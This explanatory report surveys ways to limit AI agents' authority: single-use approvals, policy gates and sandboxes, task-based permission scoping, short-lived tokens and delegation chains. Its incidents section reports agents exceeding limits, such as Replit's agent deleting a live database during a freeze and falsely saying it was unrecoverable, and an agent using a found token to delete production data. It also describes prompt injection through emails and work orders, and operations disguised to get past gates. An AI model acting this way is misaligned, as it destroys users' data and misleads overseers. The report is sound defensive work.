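On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect change in the tests. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the comparison, all 27 incorrect database changes and all 117 incorrect changes in the other business tasks went through. The checks typically added about a millisecond on local tasks, far less than the model's response would take.

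EffectMatch can cancel a change because a database can hold it in a provisional state before saving it, but a breaker has no such state. A distributor could simulate the switching first and then compare the real result with the simulation. This might stop the next command but would not undo the first.

### Approvals that work only once

If the executor accepts an approval twice, one decision can produce two actions. Jing's early version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Once Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked every attempt. The executor records the use, because otherwise a fault in another component could make a used approval appear unused.

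Single-use tokens can still let an action run twice if the system issues a second token for the same decision. Xu and colleagues describe a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the money has moved, so it requests the transfer again. A system that records only which tokens have been used will issue a new one, and the agent will transfer another $500.

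Agents often make such repeat requests. Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome unclear in four ways. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed the same action again. The rate was 58.0% when an acknowledgement went missing and 24.0% after a handover or restart. Every run included an unclear outcome, so these rates do not measure how often duplicates would occur in ordinary work. Operators should still expect repeats whenever communication fails, which happens on remote industrial sites.

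The remedy is to count uses against the human's decision. Xu and colleagues keep a permanent record

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e, b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the action in a standard form, $e$ is the user's confirmation and $b$ is the number of times the action may happen. The system then has to satisfy

$$N_{\text{issue}}(\alpha) \leq b, \qquad N_{\text{admit}}(\alpha) \leq b, \qquad N_{\text{effect}}(\alpha) \leq b$$

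These count the uses the system makes available, the uses the executor starts and the changes that happen. For the $500 transfer, $b = 1$, and a second request maps to the same record however many new tokens the agent asks for. The standard form matters because an agent may word the repeat differently. In a separate test, converting requests to a standard form cut the share of equivalent requests that the system failed to recognise from 13.9% to 0.9%.

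The executor marks a use as started before it sends the command, and attaches a key that it reuses if it retries. A bank that has already processed that key returns the earlier result without paying again. Xu and colleagues found no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests with forced crashes, but duplicates returned when they removed the receiving system's ability to recognise the key. An operator would therefore need to know whether its equipment can recognise such keys before relying on this method. Sending "open breaker 3" twice is usually harmless, but a second "raise the voltage by one step" would raise the voltage again. If the equipment cannot recognise a repeat, the executor should read the equipment's current state before trying again.

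Approving every use separately takes time, and some work is routine. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes approvals that let a reviewer accept a pattern of operations once, so that matching operations need no further decision. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and excluding higher-risk operations. A distributor might reasonably accept this for reading sensors, but a standing approval to operate breakers would restore the standing permission that the task grant replaced.

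### How much the gate and the sandbox stopped

Jing's main experiment measured what these controls achieve together. It had 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations;
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation;
- 31 cases of altered content or misused approvals;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file.

Jing fixed the cases before testing and compared eight variants of the system, from direct execution to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. A sandbox limits which files and other resources a program can reach, whatever the program asks for. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so Jing calculated the success rate from the other 117. Five variants show most clearly what each addition achieved:

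| Configuration | Disguised operations let through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate and file check | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate, file check and sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised operations that had passed the full gate. The gate missed them because a computer often has several names for one file and several ways to reach it, and the gate's rules did not cover them all. The operating system has to work out which file a command refers to before the command can access it, so a sandbox can refuse access without recognising the disguise. Jing also tested 88 of the attacks with the real sandbox on and off. Switching it off let another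 45 (51.1%) run, and the sandbox never made an attack succeed.

An operator that bought only the gate should therefore expect something closer to the 30.8%. A computer's sandbox also cannot restrain a breaker once the executor has sent a valid command. The nearest equivalent is probably a limit in the substation's controller, which could reject commands for any breaker outside the task.

The sandbox caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder, for example, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Aligning the two sets of rules might remove some of these refusals without weakening either control.

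As in the test of instructions, Jing counted every "ask" verdict as if the action had gone ahead. An alert human reviewer might have stopped some of the 36 operations. On the same assumption, even the version with the sandbox wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations.

The system refused to act in 87.5% of the fault tests, but in the others it let actions go ahead even though part of the protection had failed. Jing also found four programming errors, including one that made the system always refuse two kinds of request. This made the system look safer, because a feature that never works cannot let an attack through. Another fault caused the log to lose records.

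The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 94 disguised operations against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The two rates agree mostly by luck, because the model had predicted that a different five operations would take effect. One of the five that did take effect deleted a file outside the agent's working folder, which the sandbox should have prevented.

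The study has one author, who ran it on one Windows computer, and nobody appears to have repeated it elsewhere. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.1% to 14.0% for the 7.7% figure and 5.2% to 22.2% for the refused tasks. The models that relied on instructions alone faced a smaller selection of cases, so their results are not directly comparable with the gate's. Jing also excluded collusion between agents. Even so, the fall from 98.3% to 30.8% is large enough to support moving the decision outside the model, and the further fall to 7.7% is a good reason to add controls beyond the gate.

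### Keeping writing and running apart in L3M

*L3M*, the Amazon system described earlier, is designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. Its developers reason that the model can then do anything its grant permits but nothing more, so they put most of their effort into the grant.

An agent cannot widen its own grant because it cannot write to the system's grant store. A human sets the first grant, and the system refuses any request to give a child agent more than its parent has. The system gives the model only the tools that its grant covers. Text hidden in an email may cause the model to attempt something outside the grant, but it will have no tool for doing so.

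L3M applies the same principle to programs. An agent may edit a build file, which lists the commands for assembling a piece of software, but only a human can approve it. The approval records a fingerprint of the file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so changing any of them cancels the approval. The model also cannot change an approved action by supplying extra arguments when the file runs. Where L3M splits building and running between two agents, the build process still executes code that the builder wrote, so the builder also has to work inside a sandbox.

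Jing tested whether attacks succeeded, whereas L3M's developers used Lean, a programming language that can verify proofs, to prove that individual checks work as specified. The proofs give much stronger assurance about each check than a few hundred test cases could, but none covers the system as a whole. The checks also don't assess whether a permitted action is wise. L3M has a broad permission called "wild" that can give an agent direct access to the computer, outside the sandbox, and an operator who grants it loses much of the protection.

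Restricting authority made the agents less capable. L3M's developers gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It solved 41.7% of the tasks with a general command line and no review, but only 27.0% when restricted to tools whose effects the system could undo or had limited in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it solved 59.5% with every permission check switched off. The developers attribute the gap between 41.7% and 59.5% to L3M's lack of tuning. Having a second model review each command barely changed the success rate but added about 85% more model calls.

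The loss of about a third of the solved tasks is much larger than Jing's 11.1% refusal rate. Terminal-Bench tasks are long and open-ended, so an agent often needs a tool that nobody planned for, while most of Jing's cases involved a single operation. An agent that proposes commands for two named breakers is closer to Jing's cases, so limiting it to a short list of tools would probably stop it from completing fewer tasks than in Terminal-Bench.

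## Working out which permissions a task needs

Before an operator can limit an agent to a few tools, someone has to choose them. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, the agent instead worked with whatever permissions its user, its platform or a stored credential provided.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and host software. SaaStr recounts that the agent deleted a live database holding records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But development work and the live application shared one database, so the agent could still write to the live data during the freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, which Lemkin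 then recovered manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post reproduced by NDTV. The company then separated the two databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default.

Amazon disputes the cause of the second incident, a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the newspaper reported that Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. According to The Decoder's summary of the same report, the agent had its operator's permissions and did not need a second person's approval. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says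 the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denies that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

Both accounts describe a role with more permissions than the job required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but this does not by itself reduce the role's permissions.

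The third case, from April 2026, is the clearest example of a standing permission. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how an agent trying to fix an unrelated problem found an access token on a customer's computer and used it to delete the customer's live database from Railway, a hosting company. The customer's founder, Crane, recalls in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* creating the token for routine work on domain names, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which kind to pick. Railway recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

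None of these incidents involved an attacker. The companies could restore what they had lost, but a hospital cannot undo a wrong dose once a patient has received it.

### The grant as a set

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, start from a mapping. Each task $t$ maps to a set of tools $T(t)$, and each of those tools $s$ maps to the operations $O(t,s)$ that the task may perform with it. The task's needs are then

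$$N(t) = \{(s, x) : s \in T(t),\ x \in O(t,s)\}$$

An entry might be "breaker 3, propose opening".

Two limits apply to this set: the role ceiling $C(r)$ and the rights $U(u)$ of the user who delegates the task. Without $U(u)$, a user could obtain through the agent what they may not do themselves. The permissions that pass both limits are

$$K = N(t) \cap C(r) \cap U(u)$$

The system then removes forbidden combinations. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, writes each rule so that it specifies which half of a pair to remove. If $F$ is a list of pairs $(p, q)$, each meaning "a task that holds $p$ may not also hold $q$", the grant is

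$$G = K \setminus \{q : (p, q) \in F,\ p \in K,\ q \in K\}$$

Suppose a shift engineer asks the substation agent to move load from the hot transformer to the northern line and tell the contractor. To do this safely, someone must close breaker 4, which connects the northern line, and then open breaker 3. The system that derives the permissions proposes five:

| Permission | Within the ceiling? | Within the engineer's rights? | Outcome |
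|---|---|---|---|
| Read network data | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Propose opening breaker 3 | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Propose closing breaker 4 | Yes | No, another control room runs it | Removed |
| Change a relay setting | No | Yes | Removed |
| Send email outside the company | Yes | Yes | Removed, because the task also reads network data |

Every rule has worked as intended, and the resulting grant is dangerous. The agent may propose opening breaker 3 but not closing breaker 4, and if the engineer approves the only command it can offer, customers lose power. The relay permission was a mistake, so removing it costs nothing, and the engineer can write to the contractor. The breaker 4 permission was essential. If $N^*(t)$ is what the task really needs, the system should start work only when

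$$N^*(t) \subseteq G$$

Permissions in $G$ but not in $N^*(t)$ are over-grants, and those in $N^*(t)$ but not in $G$ are under-grants. The difficulty is that the system has only $N(t)$, an estimate of $N^*(t)$.

The estimate also has to be detailed enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which to limit an agent, including which tools it can see, which one the current step requires, which object or amount it may specify, and how much data comes back. A permission to "open a breaker" that doesn't specify the breaker's number covers every breaker in the region. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make the same point about banking in *PAuth*. Today's permissions typically cover the transfer function in general, even when the user's task implies only a transfer of $100 to Bob.

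### Tasks with more than one smallest grant

Operators can rarely write permissions this precisely, because online services offer them in ready-made bundles called scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked whether a task always has one smallest sufficient set of scopes. For a set of scopes $S$, let $A(S)$ be all the operations they permit together. The set is sufficient for a task if $A(S)$ includes every operation the task requires, and one set is smaller than another if it permits a proper subset of the other's operations.

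Sometimes two sets of permissions are each sufficient for a task, but neither contains the other. To read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either a scope that permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data, or a read-only scope that permits 565 operations across 27 services. A plant operator would probably prefer the read-only scope, since reading too much may leak data but cannot move equipment. A bank worried about disclosure might choose the other.

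Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no single smallest set of permissions that would suffice, compared with 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resource groupings. Agents in daily use may meet such cases more or less often, since the tasks were generated from the tables.

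Risk levels alone are not enough to choose between permissions. Microsoft assigns the same level to two permissions that can each manage a certain kind of access grant, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software requests an operation) and the other 11. Xu also gave six leading language models 1,708 choices between sufficient grants. The models avoided needlessly inclusive grants 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of choices another option was at least as good as the one they chose on all four of Xu's measures of risk. These measures count operations, changes, services reached and administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

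### Rules, a judge or the agent's own plan

The oldest way to work out a task's permissions is for a person to write a list for each kind of task. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends permission boundaries of this kind, backed by temporary credentials and tighter limits for high-risk operations. A colleague can check the list before anyone uses it, and text the agent reads, such as a contractor's email, cannot change it. The list will not cover a task that nobody foresaw, but this matters less in a control room that already has written switching procedures. Hand-written lists are therefore probably the best starting point for hazardous work.

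For tasks with no entry, Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, propose a language model as judge. The agent submits its goal. The judge receives a list of tools, each with a risk score $\rho(s)$, and drafts the permissions. It also reports the risk of the whole task, for which the paper suggests the highest score of any tool involved:

$$R = \max_{s \in T(t)} \rho(s)$$

Finally it estimates its own uncertainty $v$ on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to do this is to run the judge several times and measure how far its drafts differ. The request goes to a human if

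$$R > \theta_R \quad \text{or} \quad v > \theta_v$$

and otherwise the system approves it automatically. In one of the paper's two examples, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall scores 9.5 out of 10 for risk and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so with thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6 the request goes to a security analyst. An agent that posts a daily count of sales leads scores 3.0 and 0.10 and proceeds unattended.

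Fleming and colleagues chose those numbers as illustrations and ran no experiments. Their uncertainty estimate could be useful for catching inconsistent answers, since Jing's models often contradicted themselves about the same command. But it would miss consistent mistakes, and if the task description is misleading, the judge may produce the same wrong draft every time. Because the method takes the maximum risk, ten low-risk permissions score no higher than one, even if together they let the agent leak a customer list. In a substation, almost every useful command would exceed the risk threshold, so the judge would mostly pass work to the engineer.

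Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the language model out of the decision. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A conventional optimisation program then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

$$\text{minimise} \sum_v c(v)\, x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \geq 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the program selects scope $v$ and 0 if not, $V_i$ is the set of scopes that permit call $i$, and $c(v)$ is the number of operations that scope $v$ permits. Suppose a plan requires one sensor reading and one breaker command. A sensor scope permits 12 operations, a command scope 8, and a scope for the whole substation 35. The program selects the sensor and command scopes, for a total of 20 operations. If neither MiniScope nor the user has already granted these scopes, the user has to approve them.

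Zhu and colleagues compared this program with language models that chose scopes for the same plans, using synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Proprietary models found the least permissive set of scopes that would suffice 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as the program's, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many. Those models date from 2025, and Xu's later results suggest that newer ones choose better, at least from a list of options. The program still has the advantage of giving the same answer every time, and MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

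The program also exposed surplus permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested scopes covering 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32, and the extra operations included changing and deleting email. Surplus permissions can also come from an agent's add-ons. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and found that 6,590, nearly one in ten, could do more than the user's task required.

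A grant derived from a plan can only be as modest as the plan. If the agent plans to download data for the whole region when one substation's sensors would do, the optimisation program will find the smallest grant for the regional download. Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent look first for a different plan. For a goal $g$, let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve it to an acceptable standard $q$, and let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires. The agent searches for

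$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

and asks for more only if it finds none.

### Noyan's test of a trained classifier

A trained classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires. Noyan, an independent researcher, published the most detailed test of one in September 2026. The data are 600 task descriptions from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it requires out of 15, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan sorted the permissions into three risk tiers with weights of 3, 2 and 1. There are four in the highest tier, eight in the middle and three in the lowest, so an agent that holds everything has an exposure of

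$$4 \times 3 + 8 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 31$$

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. The model gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants those that exceed a cutoff. Riskier permissions have higher cutoffs. The recommended setting uses 0.8 for the riskiest of the three tiers, 0.6 for the middle tier and 0.4 for the least risky.

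| Controls in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is the best available measure of what task-based authorisation adds to roles, but the baseline is an agent with all 15 permissions, which is more than a sensible role would allow. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling. The score also rises when the system removes a permission the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came entirely from such mistakes, in two tasks that legitimately needed permissions outside their department's ceiling.

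The small surplus in the classifier's grants is a better sign of its quality. Its average grant had a weight of 4.89, of which only 0.53 was for permissions the task did not need.

The classifier's main problem is under-granting, which left 21% of test tasks without a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan set two targets for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and average precision across the permissions (the share of granted permissions that the task really requires) should be at least 0.90. The classifier met the precision target but missed the other by a wide margin. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 21% runs from roughly 14% to 30%, so chance is unlikely to explain the miss.

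Changing the cutoffs did not solve it. Noyan compared RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic that saw six examples and had no special training:

| Cutoffs for high, medium and low risk | RoBERTa: surplus weight | RoBERTa: tasks with all they need | Haiku: surplus weight | Haiku: tasks with all they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
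| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |

Haiku completed more tasks, but with more surplus permissions. None of the six settings Noyan tried met both targets with either model. Larger models might do better, but Noyan did not test any.

Part of the problem is how broadly the permissions are defined. "Read a database" covers both a public price list and the payroll, and alone accounted for 34% of RoBERTa's weighted surplus. Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data are. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of permitted cases cut the share of tasks with a missing permission from 21% to 18%. The remaining omissions were spread almost evenly across twelve permissions, so no single fix would remove them.

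The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Noyan then assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier, leaving the agent with every permission in its department's ceiling. In that case the rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6.0% and 31.1% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from a forbidden pair and lost it because the ceiling also contained the other. Checking combinations while the agent works, as Muruaga's gate does, should avoid most of this loss. Noyan recommends that approach but has not tested it.

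### When an unfinished task is dangerous

Giving an agent too few permissions stops the task immediately, while giving it too many does no harm until an attacker exploits the extra permissions or the agent uses them by mistake. Noyan prefers granting too few because an attacker gains nothing from it. In an office that is usually right, since a stalled report means a delay and perhaps a request to a manager.

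The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the task needs a permission, $c_o$ the expected cost of granting it unnecessarily and $c_u$ the cost of wrongly withholding it. Granting is the better choice when $q\,c_u > (1-q)\,c_o$, which means

$$q > \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

If the classifier's confidences are accurate probabilities, Noyan's cutoff of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions implies that granting an unneeded permission is four times as bad as withholding a needed one. The cutoff of 0.4 for the safest permissions implies that it is only two-thirds as bad.

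Those ratios can be badly wrong in a plant. Suppose an agent at a waterworks may stop a pump for maintenance but lacks permission to start the standby pump. The first command succeeds, the second fails and the pressure drops. Discovering the missing permission before the first command would only delay the work, but discovering it afterwards may leave a town without water. If withholding the permission is nine times as harmful as granting it needlessly, the cutoff falls to 0.1, and the agent will be given dangerous permissions on little evidence that it needs them.

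Lowering the cutoff is therefore a poor remedy. It is better to check before the first command that the grant covers the whole procedure, including the steps that return the equipment to a safe state, and to ask an engineer if it does not. A missing permission then only delays the work until the engineer answers, but in an emergency the work cannot wait. For procedures that must not stop halfway, the operator should write the full list of permissions by hand and grant all of them or none.

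This check matters most for long procedures. If a classifier wrongly withholds each needed permission 5% of the time, independently, a task that needs two permissions will lack at least one in about 10% of cases, and a task that needs ten will lack at least one in about 40%.

### Poisoned, vague and changing tasks

A classifier or judge that reads the task description will also read anything an attacker has put there. For example, an attacker could add a line to a contractor's work order saying that the job requires access to the protection relays. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too many permissions if the description were poisoned. All 600 descriptions are legitimate, so the 84.4% doesn't measure performance under attack. The role ceiling would still exclude the relays, which is a good reason to keep it even though it added almost nothing in the test.

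Setting the limit early also helps. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that sets the limit for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. Text the agent reads later cannot raise the limit. CapScope cannot help if the hostile text is already in the request, and Zhu and colleagues point out that users often paste in material from elsewhere without meaning to vouch for it. At the substation, the engineer should write the task in their own words instead of forwarding the contractor's email.

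Vague requests cause problems even without an attacker. After the gym-booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) listed ambiguous instructions among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely. "Deal with the transformer alarm" might mean checking a sensor, starting a fan or cutting power to a thousand customers, and each requires different permissions. A classifier will therefore grant too few permissions for some of these readings if it is cautious, or too many for others if it is generous.

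Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent first receives enough access to investigate, then looks for a plan that fits its existing grant, and separately requests anything more. For the alarm, the first grant could be read-only. Once the agent has found the cause, the engineer can issue a second grant that specifies the breakers.

Plans also change after work has begun. In an example from *MiniScope*, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. This needs a new permission, so MiniScope prompts the user for approval. The user refuses, and the task stops. This defence works only when the new step falls outside the existing grant. An agent that may already send email could be misled into writing to the wrong person, and MiniScope would not detect this. MiniScope also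 keeps earlier permissions when it adds new ones, so an agent in a long session can accumulate more than its current step requires. Noyan's classifier has the opposite weakness. It sets the grant once, at the start, so the result is an under-grant if the agent later discovers that it needs another permission.

A system that lets plans change has to separate information that helps the agent choose within its existing permissions from information that would expand them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient the user has already permitted, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else cannot make that person a permitted recipient. Likewise, the substation agent could use a temperature reading to choose between its two breakers, but an email should never give it access to a third.

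These methods still lack evidence from a real plant. Noyan's labels came from a language model that read the fictional company's policy. Independent experts agreed with the labels almost perfectly (a score of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement), which suggests the policy was clear but doesn't show that real work is as clear. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have memorised what each one usually does. Zhu and colleagues used requests written by a language model, and Xu generated tasks from published tables.

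An operator could build a better test from its own work orders by having engineers label the permissions each job required. Using past logs instead would take less work, but they mostly record routine jobs. A relief valve that staff open once in ten years might not appear in them, and a classifier trained on those logs would probably withhold permission to open the valve when it was needed.

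## Issuing, passing on and withdrawing permissions

After deciding which permissions a task needs, an operator has to issue them to the agent and withdraw them afterwards. At 9:10 the shift engineer, Ruiz, signs a task grant that lets the substation agent read the transformer's sensors and propose one command for each of breakers 3 and 4 until 11:00. A service then turns the grant into a credential. The agent presents this credential with every request, and the policy gate can verify it. The credential covers only reading and proposing, because the executor keeps the breaker credentials.

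Before it issues anything, the service has to identify the program making the request. A password in a configuration file is weak proof of identity, since anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. Workload identity replaces the stored password with a signed statement of identity that lasts perhaps an hour. The platform that runs the agent issues this statement after checking facts such as which program the agent is and which machine it runs on. The issuing service checks the statement, finds Ruiz's grant and issues a token that expires at eleven. On every request, the gate checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether the grant covers the request. Many plant controllers cannot check credentials, so the executor has to make the last check.

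Microsoft's security guidance for agents recommends giving each agent a stable identity and time-limited permissions. The agent holds a minimal set between tasks, receives more for a specific task and loses the extra permissions when the task ends. Microsoft also recommends that every service handling a request repeat the permission check, because a service that relies on the previous one's check becomes the weakest point in the chain.

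A short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. If the token has $n$ requests and $L$ minutes left, and the thief can make $r$ requests a minute, the number of misused requests is at most

$$\min(n,\ rL)$$

Someone who steals a token that lasts ten minutes and has two requests left can make at most two requests, however fast the attack. A standing credential has no time or request limit, so it works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it. The drawback of short-lived tokens is that one may expire between two commands that belong together. Automatic renewal solves this, but only if the issuing service checks each time that the grant is still in force. Without that check, the agent effectively has a standing permission again.

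### What ordinary scopes leave out

Most online services issue tokens through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to read their calendar. An OAuth token lists its scopes as short labels such as "files.read", along with an expiry time and the name of the service that should accept it. Token exchange, an extension of the standard, lets a program swap one token for another, usually with narrower permissions. The new token can name both the person and the program acting for them, so the substation's systems would receive a token naming the load agent as acting for Ruiz.

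Unless a log names both the agent and whoever it acted for, an investigator may be unable to tell whose authority the agent used. Microsoft describes logs that record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call or under which role. AIMS, a draft standard for agent identity, treats agents as ordinary workloads with delegated authority. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, it stresses that the user's context must be preserved for authorisation and audit. NIST's identity project also covers the question of how far such standards suit agents.

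Scopes are too coarse for a task grant. *Authorization Architectures* notes that "files.read" does not specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses, or an expiry tied to the end of the task. A scope for operating breakers would similarly not specify which breaker, how many times it may be operated, or how many customers may lose power. The token does expire at a set time, but if that time is eleven and the agent finishes at half past nine, the token still works for another hour and a half.

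These limits can disappear even when everyone does their job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential for sending mail. The mail service verifies the credential, finds it valid and would deliver the summary to Bob. In simplified form, if $P$ is the set of effects that the user approved and $E$ the set that the credentials and checks allow, the system needs

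$$E \subseteq P$$

Here $E$ contains a message to Bob and $P$ does not. Either the mail service has to check the recipient, or another component has to do so before the request reaches the service. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry details such as an amount and a payee, but these details help only if the receiving service enforces them.

Some limits depend on facts that are unknown when the token is issued. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of transferring a quarter of a bank balance, which no fixed scope can describe because the amount depends on the balance at the time. Its proposed system, PAuth, treats the user's task as the authorisation. It permits the operations needed to carry out the task faithfully, and no permission remains afterwards. This approach depends heavily on interpreting the task correctly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*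 (2025) proposes translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can review and software can enforce. Ruiz would then see "breakers 3 and 4, one command each" before signing, and could correct a wrong number.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers responsibility and authority as well as work, so someone has to remain accountable for the result. The basic rule is that an agent may narrow the authority it received when passing it on, but never widen it.

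Muruaga expresses the rule as a way of combining two scopes. Each scope $S$ consists of permitted resources $R$, permitted action types $A$, permitted classes of data $D$ and banned pairs of actions $X$. When one party delegates to another, the four parts of the combined scope are

$$X = X_1 \cup X_2, \quad R = R_1 \cap R_2, \quad A = A_1 \cap A_2, \quad D = D_1 \cap D_2$$

Combining two scopes keeps only the permissions found in both, along with every ban found in either. Nobody further down the chain can therefore restore a permission that someone higher up removed.

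A macaroon is a signed token that enforces this rule without a call to the issuing service at each link. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction, but cannot remove an earlier one. In the substation, a chain with three links might look like this:

| Link | Restriction added | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz to the load agent | $c_1$: read sensors, propose commands for breakers 3 and 4, until 11:00 | All of that |
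| Load agent to a switching agent | $c_2$: breaker 3 and its sensors only, until 10:30 | Read sensors and propose commands for breaker 3 until 10:30 |
| Switching agent to a forecasting agent | $c_3$: reading only, until 10:00 | Read breaker 3's sensors until 10:00 |

The issuing service starts with a secret key $K$ and an identifier, such as "task 31, for Ruiz". It computes a signature $s_0$ using a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

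$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The forecasting agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and $s_3$. To drop $c_3$ it would need $s_2$, which it cannot work out from $s_3$. It could add a fourth restriction, "breaker 5, until noon", but the gate requires every restriction to hold, and no request can concern breaker 3 and breaker 5 at once. The gate, which shares the key $K$, recomputes the series of signatures and rejects the token if the last one does not match.

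Ruiz's name is part of the identifier, so changing it would also break the signature. The gate can therefore log Ruiz as the person behind a request that arrives three links later. The signatures do not prove who added each restriction, so a complete record of the chain needs a separate signature from each party. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its restrictions, unless the gate also requires the holder to prove its identity.

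Software can enforce narrowing only if it can determine which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that this ordering differs between fields. "Breaker 3" is clearly narrower than "every breaker in the substation", but the narrower permission is not always safer. At a waterworks, permission to add up to 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre is narrower than permission to add up to 4, but too little chlorine can make people ill, so an engineer also has to set a minimum.

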